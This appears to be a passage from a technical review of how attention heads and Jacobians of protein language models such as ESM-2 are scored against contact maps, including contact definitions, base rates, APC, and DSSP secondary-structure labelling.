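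Papers define the sequence-separation bands differently. *SPOT-Contact-LM* starts short-range at 7, while *Comparing co-evolution methods and their application to template-free protein structure prediction* counts everything from 5 to 23 as short-range. *Inter-Residue Distance Prediction From Duet Deep Learning Models* ends medium-range below 24 and starts long-range above 24, so pairs exactly 24 apart belong to neither.

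### Pair counts and base rates

A protein of length L has (L − s)(L − s + 1)/2 residue pairs at least s positions apart. For L = 100, there are 4,950 pairs in total, of which 4,465 are at least 6 positions apart and 2,926 at least 24.

| Separation | Pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 485 | 9.8% |
| 6 to 11 | 549 | 11.1% |
| 12 to 23 | 990 | 20.0% |
| 24 or more | 2,926 | 59.1% |

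The base rate is the number of contacts divided by the number of eligible pairs, and it depends heavily on the definition. The simplest case is a protein that consists of one straight 100-residue helix, with no other structure:

| Cα cutoff | Base rate, all pairs | Base rate, separation 6 or more | Base rate, separation 24 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 ångström | 7.9% (390 contacts) | 0% | 0% |
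| 10 ångström | 11.7% (579 contacts) | 2.1% (94 contacts) | 0% |

In a compact protein, a wider cutoff also adds contacts between residues that are far apart in the sequence. A sphere with a radius of 10 ångström has almost twice the volume of one with a radius of 8 ångström, so a buried residue has roughly twice as many neighbours within the wider cutoff.

The base rate also falls as proteins get longer, because the number of contacts grows roughly in proportion to length (L) while the number of pairs grows with L². If a protein has 1.5 contacts per residue at a separation of 6 or more, the base rate is 3.4% (150/4,465) at 100 residues and 0.8% (600/77,815) at 400. Base rates can differ even between proteins of equal length. In one CASP assessment, a list of L/5 pairs equalled anywhere from 13.4% to 90.4% of a target's true contacts, so contacts per residue varied almost sevenfold.

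A base rate also depends on whether nearby pairs are counted. Rao and colleagues rank only the pairs within a band of sequence separations, so attention to neighbours doesn't affect a head's score. Vig and colleagues' formula counts pairs fewer than six positions apart as non-contacts. Under that formula, a head that puts half its strong weights on adjacent residues and half on true contacts would score 0.5, but it could score 1 if nearby pairs were excluded.

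### Definitions in use

| Study | Atom | Cutoff (ångström) | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | Not specified in their definition | 8 | 6 or more |
| Rao and colleagues | Cβ | 8 | 6–11, 12–23, 24 or more; also 3–5 for local contacts |
| Zhang and colleagues | Cα | 10 | More than 24 |
| Thorstenson, on Zhang and colleagues' proteins | Cβ, with Cα for glycine | 8 | 24 or more |
| Thorstenson, on CAMEO targets | Cα | 8 | 24 or more |
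| Setlur and colleagues | Cα | 8 and 12 | Outside a window of 10 residues on either side; more than 12 for their long-range count |

Instead of labelling pairs, Setlur and colleagues count each residue's neighbours outside the window and use the counts as inputs to their classifier.

The absolute scores of these studies are not comparable, because changing the definition of a contact turns errors into correct predictions without any change in the model. Rao and colleagues found that most of ESM-1b's false contacts were within four steps of a true one on the contact map. For example, a predicted contact between residues 40 and 90 is 1 + 2 = 3 steps from a true contact between residues 41 and 92. Many of these near misses could become contacts under a looser definition. Not all false contacts would, since even among predictions with a probability of at least 0.9, 52.5% of proteins had a false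 contact more than four steps from any true one.

For this reason, Thorstenson warns against comparing absolute precisions with those of Zhang and colleagues, and relies on the difference between methods scored under the same definition. Thorstenson also writes that Zhang and colleagues scored the top L pairs, but Zhang and colleagues' methods section gives L/2. The same caution applies within Thorstenson's paper, where precision falls sharply from Zhang and colleagues' proteins to the CAMEO targets. Thorstenson attributes the drop to pretraining overlap and harder targets, but the atom also changes from Cβ to Cα between the two sets, which could account for some of it.

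Adjusting for the base rate helps only partly. *CovET*, a method for finding residues that vary together, subtracts the base rate from the area under the precision–recall curve, because a random predictor is expected to score the base rate. Dividing by the base rate instead can give a different result. A precision of 0.50 at a base rate of 0.02 and a precision of 0.54 at a base rate of 0.06 are both 0.48 above chance, but the first is 25 times its base rate and the second is nine times its base rate. When the coordinates are available, rescoring both models under the same contact definition is better.

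### Contacts between copies of a chain

A homo-oligomer is a complex of several copies of the same chain. A contact map built from only one chain labels contacts between copies as non-contacts. In Rao and colleagues' two-copy complex, PDB entry 5mlt, ESM-1b predicted contacts between the copies around residues 215 and 415.

To find contacts between copies of a chain, a researcher can measure the shortest distance in the biological assembly between residue i in one copy and residue j in any other. Each pair is then in contact within a chain, in contact only between copies, or not in contact. Suppose a head's 50 highest-scoring pairs contain 30, 8 and 12 of these, respectively. Precision is 0.60 if between-copy contacts count as errors, 0.71 (30/42) if the researcher leaves them out, and 0.76 if they count as contacts.

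Counting pairs that touch only between copies of the chain as contacts can only raise the head's score, so the increase alone is weak evidence that the head follows the interface. A better test uses only pairs that are not in contact within a chain. Of the head's 20 such pairs, 8 (40%) touch between copies. That supports the claim only if 40% is well above the share among all such pairs in the protein.

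Near the symmetry axis of a two-copy complex, a residue can touch the same residue in the other copy. Their sequence separation is zero, so the separation filter removes the pair even though the two residues are on different chains.

Between-copy contacts don't explain every distant error. Rao and colleagues also show that ESM-1b predicted a band of false contacts between residues about 30 positions apart in CTCF, a protein built from repeated units. A classical coevolution method gave the same false contacts. Rao and colleagues did not measure how common either kind of error is, so a researcher should check the assembly before attributing a false contact to a partner chain.

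### Distances instead of a yes-or-no label

An 8 ångström cutoff gives different labels to pairs at 7.9 and 8.1 ångström, but the same label to pairs at 8.1 and 40. Distance bins keep more information. *Inter-Residue Distance Prediction From Duet Deep Learning Models* follows trRosetta in using 36 bins of 0.5 ångström from 2 to 20, plus one for pairs that are not in contact. CASP has used a coarser set of ten, from "at most 4 ångström" to "over 20". Bins suit a predictor that outputs a probability for each bin, but an attention head gives only one weight per pair.

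For a head, a simple alternative is a soft label that falls gradually around the cutoff, such as

sᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(dᵢⱼ − 8))

with dᵢⱼ in ångström. The average soft label of the top-ranked pairs then replaces precision, and the average over all eligible pairs replaces the base rate. Suppose one head's top four pairs are 5, 7, 8.3 and 8.5 ångström apart, and another's are 5, 7, 20 and 25. Both have a precision of 0.5 at the usual cutoff, but their soft scores are 0.62 and 0.42.

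A rank correlation between attention weights and distances needs no cutoff. However, most pairs in a large protein are far apart, so the result would depend mainly on how the weights rank distant pairs, such as those 30 and 40 ångström apart. Treating every distance above 20 ångström as equal largely avoids this.

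## Scoring attention heads against contact maps

An attention head and a contact map both give a value to every pair of residues, so researchers can compare them directly. One method counts how many of the head's strong weights fall on contacts. Another ranks the pairs in each protein by weight and checks how many of the top pairs are contacts. The same model can score well on the first method and poorly on the second.

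### The share of strong attention that lands on contacts

Vig and colleagues chose a threshold θ and computed for each head

p = Σ f(i, j) · 1[αᵢⱼ > θ] / Σ 1[αᵢⱼ > θ]

Here f(i, j) is 1 if residues i and j are in contact and 0 otherwise, and 1[αᵢⱼ > θ] is 1 if the attention weight from i to j exceeds the threshold θ and 0 otherwise. Both sums run over all ordered residue pairs in all proteins. Vig and colleagues set θ to 0.3, used 5,000 proteins from the TAPE contact set, and left out attention to the start and end markers. They reported only heads with at least 100 weights above the threshold.

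The attention weights from any one position sum to 1, so at most three can exceed 0.3, and a head that spreads its attention widely may have none. The minimum of 100 such weights is low, averaging one for every 50 proteins. A head could therefore score 100% without marking any contacts in most proteins.

The formula also pools all proteins before dividing, so proteins with many strong weights dominate the result. Suppose a head has 400 strong weights in one protein, 80 of them on contacts, and 20 in another, 16 of them on contacts. The pooled score is 96/420, or 23%, although the proteins' own scores of 20% and 80% average 50%.

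| Model | Heads | Training sequences | Score of best head |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtXLNet | 480 | 216 million | 44.5% |
| TapeBert | 144 | 31 million | 44.7% |
| ProtAlbert | 768 | 216 million | 55.7% |
| ProtBert | 480 | 216 million | 58.5% |
| ProtBert-BFD | 480 | 2.1 billion | 63.2% |

In all five models, the best heads were in the deepest layers. Vig and colleagues suggest that both size and training data may have helped ProtBert-BFD. But ProtBert has the same architecture and number of parameters, so size can't explain the 4.7-point gap between them.

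### Why the 1.3% base rate is a weak comparison

Contacts make up 1.3% of all residue pairs in these proteins, so the best heads score 34 to 49 times the base rate. This comparison assumes that a head with no structural information would spread its strong weights evenly over all pairs. But a head may simply favour positions a certain distance along the chain, and contacts are more common at some separations than at others. An invented protein of 200 residues shows the effect:

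| Separation | Pairs | Contacts | Share in contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 985 | 0 (by definition) | 0% |
| 6 to 11 | 1,149 | 57 | 5.0% |
| 12 to 23 | 2,190 | 66 | 3.0% |
| 24 or more | 15,576 | 140 | 0.9% |
| All | 19,900 | 263 | 1.3% |

A head that always attended 6 to 11 positions away, whatever the fold, would score about 5%, nearly four times the base rate.

A fairer comparison uses a base rate for pairs at the same separations as the head's strong weights. For each strong weight, the researcher looks up the share of pairs at that separation that are in contact, then averages these shares. Suppose a head has 200 strong weights, of which 100 join residues 6 to 11 positions apart, 60 join residues 12 to 23 apart, and 40 join residues further apart. The matched rate is (100 × 5.0% + 60 × 3.0% + 40 × 0.9%) / 200, or 3.6%. If 20 of the weights fall on contacts, the head scores 10%,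 which is almost eight times the plain base rate but less than three times the matched rate.

The 1.3% figure can also be too strict. If a head attends mostly to adjacent residues, which never count as contacts, its matched rate is close to zero.

The choice of baseline doesn't change the conclusion about the best heads, because 44.5% is far above any plausible matched rate, but it matters for the many heads that score a few per cent. Vig and colleagues' significance test compares every head with the same 1.3%, so a head could get a small p-value just by attending more to certain separations.

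Burial can inflate a head's score, as sequence separation can. Buried residues have more neighbours than exposed ones, so a head that attends from every position to a few buried residues would also beat the base rate. The ranking method partly corrects for this.

### Ranking pairs

The ranking method scores each protein separately:

1. Average αᵢⱼ and αⱼᵢ to get a symmetric matrix F.
2. Apply average product correction (APC).
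3. Drop pairs that are too close along the chain or have an unknown label.
4. Sort the remaining pairs and take the top L, L/2 or L/5, where L is the length of the protein.
5. Compute the share of these pairs that are in contact, which is P@L, P@L/2 or P@L/5.

The final score is the average over proteins, so each protein counts equally.

Researchers first used APC on alignments, where some positions appear linked to every other position because they vary a lot or because the sequences share ancestors. Rao and colleagues apply it to each attention head:

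F′ᵢⱼ = Fᵢⱼ − Rᵢ Rⱼ / T

Rᵢ is the sum of row i, Rⱼ is the sum of column j, and T is the sum of the whole matrix. The subtracted term is the weight the pair would have if that weight depended only on each residue's total attention.

Take an invented protein of five residues, ignoring the separation filter. Residue 1 spreads its attention evenly, with 0.25 on each of the others. Every other residue puts 0.45 on residue 1, 0.30 on its partner in the fold (2 with 5, and 3 with 4) and 0.125 on each of the remaining two. Averaging the two directions gives this matrix:

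| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.125 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.90 |

The total is 5. Before correction, the four pairs that include residue 1 rank highest. APC changes the order:

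| Pairs | Weight | Subtracted term | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residue 1 with any other | 0.350 | 1.40 × 0.90 / 5 = 0.252 | 0.098 |
| 2–5 and 3–4 | 0.300 | 0.90 × 0.90 / 5 = 0.162 | 0.138 |
| The other four | 0.125 | 0.162 | −0.037 |

The two partner pairs now rank first. The row sums normally include pairs that the separation filter later drops, so a residue with strong attention to its neighbours also gets lower scores for its distant pairs. Applying APC after the filter would give slightly different rankings, so the order of the two steps should be reported with any published score.

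APC makes little difference for the best heads of ESM-2. When Thorstenson scored the 650-million-parameter model with and without it, no result changed by more than about 0.4 percentage points. But APC takes almost no compute, and it protects against heads like the one in the example.

### The ceiling on precision at L

P@L requires L pairs from every protein, including proteins that have fewer than L contacts. If a protein has C contacts in the chosen range and the list has k pairs, precision can't exceed C/k. For a protein of 100 residues with 30 long-range contacts:

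| Score | Pairs in the list | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|
| P@L | 100 | 0.30 |
| P@L/2 | 50 | 0.60 |
| P@L/5 | 20 | 1.00 |

On a 100-residue protein with 30 long-range contacts, a head that ranks all 30 first has a P@L of only 0.30. On a protein of the same length with 150 long-range contacts, a head with a P@L of 0.40 scores higher, even though 60 of its top 100 pairs are wrong.

The ceiling on P@L can be very low for real proteins. In the CASP assessment from the previous section, the number of pairs in an L/5 list was up to 90.4% of the number of contacts in a target. For the target at that maximum, a list of L pairs would contain about 4.5 times as many pairs as there are contacts, so P@L could not exceed 0.22.

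The simplest remedy is to report the average ceiling next to the average score. Another is to take exactly C pairs from each protein, so that a perfect ranking always scores 1. P@L/5 seldom reaches its ceiling, but it is noisier, because each of the 20 pairs scored in a 100-residue protein counts for five percentage points.

### Combining heads with a regression

Rao and colleagues measured how well all the heads of a model predict contacts together. ESM-1b has 33 layers with 20 heads each, or 660 heads. After symmetrising and correcting each head's matrix, they fitted a logistic regression:

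P(contact between i and j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₀ − Σₕ βₕ aₕᵢⱼ))

Here aₕᵢⱼ is the corrected weight of head h for the pair, and βₕ is that head's coefficient. The same 661 coefficients apply to every pair in every protein. An L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the βₕ, makes many of them exactly zero. Rao and colleagues fitted the regression on 20 proteins and tested it on 14,842 others.

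Their main baseline was Gremlin, which fits a Potts model to an alignment of each protein's relatives. They ran it on alignments built from ESM-1b's training sequences and on larger ones built from more databases. The table gives long-range precision as a percentage.

| Method | P@L | P@L/2 | P@L/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gremlin, ESM-1b's training sequences | 31.3 | 43.1 | 55.5 |
| Gremlin, larger alignments | 39.3 | 52.2 | 62.8 |
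| ESM-1b, best single head | 29.3 | 38.1 | 50.0 |
| ESM-1b, unweighted mean of five heads | 35.0 | 45.2 | 57.3 |
| ESM-1b, unweighted mean of ten heads | 38.5 | 49.4 | 61.1 |
| ESM-1b, regression | 41.1 | 53.3 | 66.1 |

The "best" heads here are those with the largest regression coefficients, and these may not be the heads with the highest precision on their own.

When both methods use the same sequences, the ESM-1b regression beats Gremlin by almost ten points on P@L. With the larger alignments, Gremlin comes within 1.8 points, and ESM-1b does better on only 55% of the proteins.

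Several results suggest that the regression learned very little about contacts from the labels it was fitted to, and that it barely needs contact information from solved structures to find the right heads. A regression fitted on a single protein reached a P@L of 39.2, although the result depended heavily on the protein. Over 100 random choices, the mean was 35.6 and the standard deviation 8.9, compared with a standard deviation of 0.3 for samples of 20 proteins. When Rao and colleagues replaced the structural labels with Gremlin's top predictions, the regression still reached 39.9.

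Sequences from the same protein family can give quite different contact maps, and the sequence of the solved structure doesn't always give the best one. Averaging the predictions for 64 related sequences raised P@L from 41.1 to 42.6. A low score on one protein may therefore be due more to the input sequence than to the heads.

Rao and colleagues also fitted separate regressions for four ranges of sequence separation and found 104 heads that were correlated with contacts in only one range. Another head had a strong positive correlation with contacts three to five positions apart and a strong negative one with long-range contacts. A single score over all separations would hide these differences between ranges. Ranking heads by precision alone would miss the negative correlation, which a regression can use.

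The two scoring methods can also give very different results for the same model. TapeBert's best head put 44.7% of its strong attention on contacts, but a regression over all of the model's heads had a long-range P@L of only 11.2% and a P@L/5 of 17.9%. ProtBert-BFD reached a P@L of 34.1%. The test proteins differed, but the most likely reason for the gap is that TapeBert has few strong attention weights per protein. The threshold method scores only those, while the ranking method also includes weaker weights, which are much less accurate. The share of strong attention on contacts is a fair test of whether a head ever marks contacts, but precision at L is better for testing whether a model's attention contains most of the contact map.

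### How few heads carry the signal

According to Thorstenson, Bhattacharya and colleagues found in *Single layers of attention suffice to predict protein contacts* (2021) that 6 of ProtBert-BFD's 480 heads carry most of its contact signal. Rao and colleagues' regression kept 102 of ESM-1b's 660 heads. The second figure depends on the strength of the regression's penalty, so the two are less inconsistent than they look. When Thorstenson fitted the same kind of regression to ESM-2, it kept 592 heads with a weak penalty and 54 with a strong one, but precision differed by only about one point. The number of heads a regression keeps is therefore a poor measure of how concentrated the signal is.

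Adding heads one at a time and tracking the precision is more informative. In ESM-1b, ten heads recover 38.5 of the regression's 41.1 points of precision, so most of the signal is in about 1.5% of the heads.

Thorstenson also measured how often the head with the best average over all proteins was the best head for a given protein. In the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, it ranked first for only 45% of proteins but in the top three for 93%. This model may have several heads of similar quality, which would explain why averaging them helps, since their errors would partly cancel out.

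Thorstenson proposes using this percentage to decide how many heads to average, with fewer heads for a model in which one head usually scores highest. The evidence is mixed. In the ESM-2 model with 35 million parameters, one head scores highest on 82% of proteins, but averaging 7 heads works best. In the model with 150 million parameters, one head scores highest on 83% of proteins, but averaging 20 works best. Trying several numbers of heads on the labelled proteins is safer.

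### Choosing heads with ten labelled proteins

Thorstenson's method, published in June 2026, omits the regression. It scores every head by long-range P@L/2 on ten labelled proteins, then takes an unweighted average of the ten best heads' corrected matrices. The test proteins are different from these ten.

Selecting and testing heads on separate proteins matters because the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose all 660 heads had a true precision of 0.05, and measuring it on a small sample of proteins added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best head would score about 0.11 on the proteins used to select it, but about 0.05 on new ones.

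Ten labelled proteins are enough to choose the attention heads in ESM-2 that best match contact maps. Thorstenson drew random samples from a pool of 50 labelled proteins and compared the ten heads chosen from each sample with those chosen from the whole pool. Samples of ten proteins almost always gave the same heads. With samples of three, one head sometimes differed, but precision on new proteins did not drop.

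The choice of heads matters much more than how they are combined. These are results for ESM-2 with 650 million parameters on 29 test proteins:

| Readout | Labelled proteins used | Long-range P@L/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 660 heads | None | 0.163 |
| Mean of all heads in the last 30% of layers | None | 0.303 |
| Best single head | 50 | 0.396 |
| L1 regression over all heads | 50 | 0.457 |
| Mean of the ten best heads | 50 | 0.459 |

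Twenty-nine proteins are too few to tell whether the regression or the mean of ten heads scores higher. Rao and colleagues' regression beat their ten-head mean by 2.6 points of P@L, but they tested a different model on far more proteins and chose the ten heads by regression coefficient. The mean is a reasonable default for a quick test of a new model.

The method also works on proteins that exceed the model's input limit. Thorstenson cut sequences into overlapping windows, scored each window and averaged the results where the windows overlapped. On proteins short enough to run whole, using windows of 384 residues lowered precision by only 0.1 points. Windowing keeps many contacts that truncation would lose, though not those between residues too far apart to share a window.

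### The Categorical Jacobian

The main alternative to reading attention is the Categorical Jacobian, the method behind Zhang and colleagues' couplings in the first section. It has six steps:

1. Run the model on the original sequence. At each position j, record the logit of each amino acid a, which is the model's score for it before conversion to a probability.
2. Replace residue i with another amino acid b, run the model again, and record how much each logit changed. Call this change J[i, b, j, a].
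3. Repeat for all 19 alternatives at every position.
4. Subtract the averages along each index, so that general shifts don't count as couplings.
5. For each pair of positions, square the remaining values, add them up over a and b, and take the square root. This gives an L × L matrix.
6. Set the diagonal to zero, apply APC and make the matrix symmetric.

Batra and Keluskar point out that the array before the fifth step has the same shape as a Potts model's couplings. The same processing therefore turns either into a contact map.

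The Jacobian method needs no labels, but it is slow. A protein of L residues takes 19L + 1 runs of the model (3,801 for 200 residues), while reading attention takes one. Using the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 on the same hardware, Thorstenson measured a median of 30.1 seconds per protein for the Jacobian and 0.05 seconds for the mean of ten heads.

Attention weights show where a head draws information from, but later layers may ignore that information. The Jacobian shows how changing residue i affects the model's prediction at residue j, so it is better evidence that the model uses that pair, even where its contact precision is lower.

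Thorstenson compared the methods on three sets of proteins. The older benchmark is a sample of 200 proteins from Zhang and colleagues. The low-overlap set has 29 CAMEO targets that became public after ESM-2's training data and have no close relative in a large sequence database. The third set has 16 free-modelling targets from CASP14, which have no similar known structure to use as a template. The scores are long-range P@L/2 for the 650-million-parameter ESM-2.

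| Readout | Older benchmark | Low-overlap CAMEO | CASP14 free modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single head | 0.678 | 0.396 | 0.145 |
| Mean of ten heads | 0.762 | 0.459 | 0.166 |
| Categorical Jacobian | 0.733 | 0.369 | 0.103 |

The mean of ten heads beats the Jacobian on all three sets. It leads by nine points on the low-overlap targets (p < 0.001, paired bootstrap over proteins). It also leads in ESM-2 with 3 billion parameters (0.463 against 0.369) and in ESM-1b (0.348 against 0.289), but these comparisons use the same 29 proteins, so they are not independent confirmations. In the smallest ESM-2, with 8 million parameters, the Jacobian leads 0.234 to 0.211 on the older benchmark.

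Thorstenson concludes that the contact signal is already in the attention and that the Jacobian only reconstructs it. The two methods largely agree, sharing roughly three-quarters of their top pairs, and combining them gave no gain. But the comparison is uneven, because the heads were chosen using labelled structures and the Jacobian uses none. Attention is the better choice for anyone with ten solved structures. Without any, the Jacobian is better, scoring 0.369 against 0.303 for the best label-free attention readout in the earlier table.

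Attention heads that predict contacts well don't necessarily compute them from covariation. The first section described how Batra and Keluskar renamed the amino-acid letters and found, using the Jacobian, that ESM-2 lost its contacts. ESM-2's built-in contact predictor, a regression over attention heads, lost them too. It kept 2.8% of its contacts after random renaming, and 79.3% when the swaps stayed within groups of similar amino acids.

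### Models that read from left to right

The contact signal is much weaker in ProGen2, a family of causal models, which predict each residue only from those before it. The best head in the 6.4-billion-parameter version reached a P@L/2 of 0.193 on the older benchmark, compared with 0.678 for ESM-2. Averaging ten heads lowered this to 0.112. The best head in the 2.7-billion-parameter version reached only 0.033 on a smaller sample of the same benchmark.

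Causal attention can still represent contacts, because the later residue of a pair can attend to the earlier one. Half of each attention matrix is empty, but symmetrising only halves the remaining weights and leaves their order unchanged. One possible explanation is that a causal model is never trained to predict the earlier residue from the later one, so training does less to strengthen the link between them. Thorstenson tested only one family of causal models, and these differ from ESM-2 in training data and architecture as well as in reading direction, so the result doesn't establish that reading direction is the cause. It is still a reason to check any causal model before relying on its attention.

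### Does pretraining overlap explain the lower scores?

The mean of ten heads is 30 points lower on the low-overlap targets than on the older benchmark, and the Jacobian is 36 points lower. Thorstenson treats these drops as an upper bound on how much pretraining overlap contributed to the earlier scores, and notes that harder targets also contribute to the drops. Batra and Keluskar cite the drops as proof that letter identity carries signal independent of covariation, but the drops don't prove this, because several other things changed between the two sets.

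One of them is the switch from Cβ to Cα atoms, which can also change the highest possible P@L/2. If a protein of 100 residues had 60 long-range contacts between Cβ atoms and 40 between Cα atoms, that maximum would fall from 1 to 0.8. Rescoring the 29 targets with Cβ atoms would show how much the switch matters.

The filter for overlap also makes the targets harder. Thorstenson started with 553 CAMEO targets and kept those with no match in UniRef50, a clustered version of UniProt, at 50% identity or more over at least 80% of their length. Only 56 passed. Of these, 39 were long enough to score, and Thorstenson used ten of the 39 to select heads. A protein without close relatives in the database is unlikely to be in the training data, but there is also less evolutionary evidence about its contacts. Most natural proteins with a solved structure have their own UniProt entry, so some of the 56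 may be artificial designs with no evolutionary history.

Rao and colleagues also tested their methods on 15 free-modelling targets from CASP13, and the results show how far target difficulty alone can lower precision. Gremlin has no pretraining, so it can't have memorised anything, yet its precision fell about as much as ESM-1b's. The table gives long-range P@L/2 in per cent.

| Method | Ordinary set | Harder set | Fall in points |
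|---|---|---|---|
| Gremlin | 52.2 | 23.4 (CASP13) | 28.8 |
| ESM-1b, regression | 53.3 | 25.0 (CASP13) | 28.3 |
| ESM-2, mean of ten heads | 76.2 | 45.9 (low-overlap CAMEO) | 30.3 |
| ESM-2, Categorical Jacobian | 73.3 | 36.9 (low-overlap CAMEO) | 36.4 |

P@L fell by 22.5 points for both Gremlin and ESM-1b. The comparison shows that a fall of nearly 30 points can occur without memorisation. Overlap may still have affected Thorstenson's scores, because the CASP13 targets are not the CAMEO targets.

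Thorstenson's own results on CASP14 also suggest this. ESM-2 scored lowest on those targets, even though they were not filtered for overlap and predate the model's training data. The targets are also much longer, averaging 423 residues.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found a far smaller effect in a direct experiment, reported in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained ESM-2 models with and without viral proteins. Leaving those proteins out lowered long-range P@L on viral proteins by 1.58 points at 150 million parameters, 1.70 at 650 million and 2.80 at 3 billion. Non-viral relatives of those proteins stayed in the training data, so removing every relative might lower P@L more.

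The fall isn't a strict upper bound on the effect of overlap either. The filter lets through relatives below 50% identity, which can have the same fold, so the low-overlap set may still benefit from pretraining. Overlap probably accounts for some of the 30 to 36 points, but the available evidence suggests that harder targets account for most of them. The comparison between readouts is more reliable because both methods are scored on the same proteins with the same contact definition.

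A better test would run a Potts model on both sets, define contacts by the same atom throughout, and subtract the Potts model's drop in score from the language model's. A lack of related sequences hurts both methods, but only the language model can have memorised a sequence during training. On Rao and colleagues' two sets, ESM-1b drops 28.3 points and the Potts model 28.8, a difference of −0.5 points, which gives no sign of memorisation in ESM-1b.

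## Labelling secondary structure and solvent accessibility

Secondary structure and solvent accessibility are labels for single residues rather than pairs. Both are computed from the same coordinates as contacts and depend on conventions that papers often leave unstated, such as which kinds of helix count as "helix" and how little exposed surface makes a residue "buried".

### Hydrogen bonds in DSSP

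Most secondary-structure labels come from DSSP, a program that Wolfgang Kabsch and Chris Sander published in 1983. Programmers rewrote it around 1995 and again around 2009, according to *Facilities that make the PDB data collection more powerful*. DSSP looks for hydrogen bonds between backbone groups, in which the N–H of one residue points at the C=O of another. It estimates the energy of each possible bond from four distances:

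E = 27.9 · ( 1/r(O,N) + 1/r(C,H) − 1/r(O,H) − 1/r(C,N) )

The distances are in ångström and E is in kcal/mol. The constant is the product of the partial charges DSSP assigns to the two groups (0.42 and 0.20) and a unit conversion factor (332).

Two groups count as bonded if E is below −0.5 kcal/mol, the threshold that *Computational Analysis of the Homologous Mouse Double RINGs Interface* also gives. For a straight bond with distances of 2.9, 3.1, 1.9 and 4.1 ångström, E is about −2.9 kcal/mol. A straight bond still meets the threshold when the oxygen and nitrogen are 5 ångström apart, so small errors in the coordinates rarely cause a bond to be missed.

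Crystal structures seldom include hydrogen atoms, so DSSP works out where each N–H hydrogen should be from the backbone atoms around it.

### From bonds to classes

| Letter | Class | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| H | α-helix | Consecutive bonds from the C=O of residue i to the N–H of residue i + 4 |
| G | 3₁₀-helix | The same, with i + 3 |
| I | π-helix | The same, with i + 5 |
| E | β-strand | Belongs to two or more neighbouring β-bridges |
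| B | Isolated β-bridge | Belongs to a single β-bridge |
| T | Turn | Enclosed by one helix-type bond that has no neighbour |
| S | Bend | The chain changes direction by more than 70° over five residues |
| C or blank | Coil | None of the above |

Suppose the C=O of residue 10 forms a hydrogen bond with the N–H of residue 14, and the C=O of residue 11 forms one with the N–H of residue 15. DSSP labels residues 11 to 14 as α-helix but leaves out residues 10 and 15, even though both take part in the bonds. If only the first bond were present, DSSP would label residues 11 to 13 as a turn.

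A β-bridge joins residues on two neighbouring strands. When the strands run in opposite directions, two residues form a bridge if they bond to each other in both directions, or if the residues on either side of them are linked in the same way. In the ten-residue hairpin from the first section, suppose residues 2 and 9 bond to each other in both directions, and so do 4 and 7. Residues 3 and 8 then also form a bridge, even though they don't bond to each other. These three neighbouring bridges make a ladder, so residues 2 to 4 and 7 to 9 are strand. Residues 5 and 6 are a turn because the bond from residue 4 to residue 7 encloses them. The full DSSP string is CEEETTEEEC.

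DSSP 4.0, released in 2021, added a ninth class, the polyproline helix (P), according to *Advancements in one-dimensional protein structure prediction using machine learning and deep learning*. DSSP identifies this helix by its backbone angles and assigns P only to residues that would otherwise be coil. A script written for eight classes may crash on P or, worse, count it as a helix because of its name.

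DSSP leaves the class blank for coil but omits unresolved residues from its output. A script that fills both gaps with the same default letter labels every unresolved residue as coil.

### Eight classes into three

Most tests of language models use three classes: helix, strand and other. The usual grouping, which *BLAST-based structural annotation of protein residues using Protein Data Bank* follows, counts H, G and I as helix and E and B as strand. *SOMSpec as a General Purpose Validated Self-Organising Map Tool*, on predicting secondary structure from infrared spectra, counts only H and G as helix and E as strand. *SSDraw*, a program for drawing secondary-structure diagrams, draws a helix only for at least four H in a row, and a strand only for at least three E or B in a row. An invented stretch of 24 residues shows the difference:

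| Grouping | Labels | Helix | Strand | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DSSP classes | `CGGGTTEEEESSHHHHHHTEECBC` | | | |
| H, G, I / E, B | `CHHHCCEEEECCHHHHHHCEECEC` | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| H, G / E | `CHHHCCEEEECCHHHHHHCEECCC` | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Minimum lengths | `CCCCCCEEEECCHHHHHHCCCCCC` | 6 | 4 | 14 |

A latent active on exactly the six H residues has a helix F1 of 0.8 under the first two groupings and 1 under the third. The DSSP version can also matter, because the rewrite of around 2009 included π-helix assignment, and a grouping that leaves I (π-helix) out of the helix class moves those residues to "other".

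Vig and colleagues used a different scheme with three categories: helix, strand, and turn or bend. They place both strand and turn or bend under "beta sheet". DSSP does not group them this way, and *Data set of intrinsically disordered proteins* describes turns (which have hydrogen bonds) and bends (which don't) as classes separate from the strands that make up a sheet. Turns often join two strands, as in a hairpin, but they also join helices. Attention to turns and bends in Vig and colleagues' results is therefore not evidence of attention to β-sheets.

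### Where assignment programs disagree

STRIDE, a program that uses backbone angles as well as hydrogen bonds, assigns roughly 95% of residues the same three-class label as DSSP. Programs that use Cα geometry alone agree with DSSP less often. Most disagreements are at the ends of helices and strands, where the geometry changes gradually and each program has its own rule for the last residue.

Boundary mismatches lower scores most on short segments. If a latent marks one residue more than DSSP does at each end, its precision is 0.83 (10/12) on a ten-residue helix but 0.67 (4/6) on a four-residue strand. A simple check is to mask the residues on both sides of every boundary and score again. If the score improves a lot, the latent and DSSP mark the same segments and differ mainly in where those segments start and end. The check is unsuitable for a latent that marks the boundaries themselves.

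### Measuring exposed surface

Solvent-accessible surface area is a measure of how much of a residue water can reach. Picture a ball with a radius of 1.4 ångström, about the size of a water molecule, rolling over the protein. The accessible surface is the one traced by the ball's centre. The Shrake–Rupley algorithm approximates its area:

1. Draw a sphere around each atom, with a radius equal to the atom's own radius plus 1.4 ångström.
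2. Spread a fixed number of points evenly over each sphere.
3. Discard every point that lies inside another atom's sphere.
4. Multiply the share of points that remain by the area of the sphere.
5. Add up the areas of all atoms in the residue.

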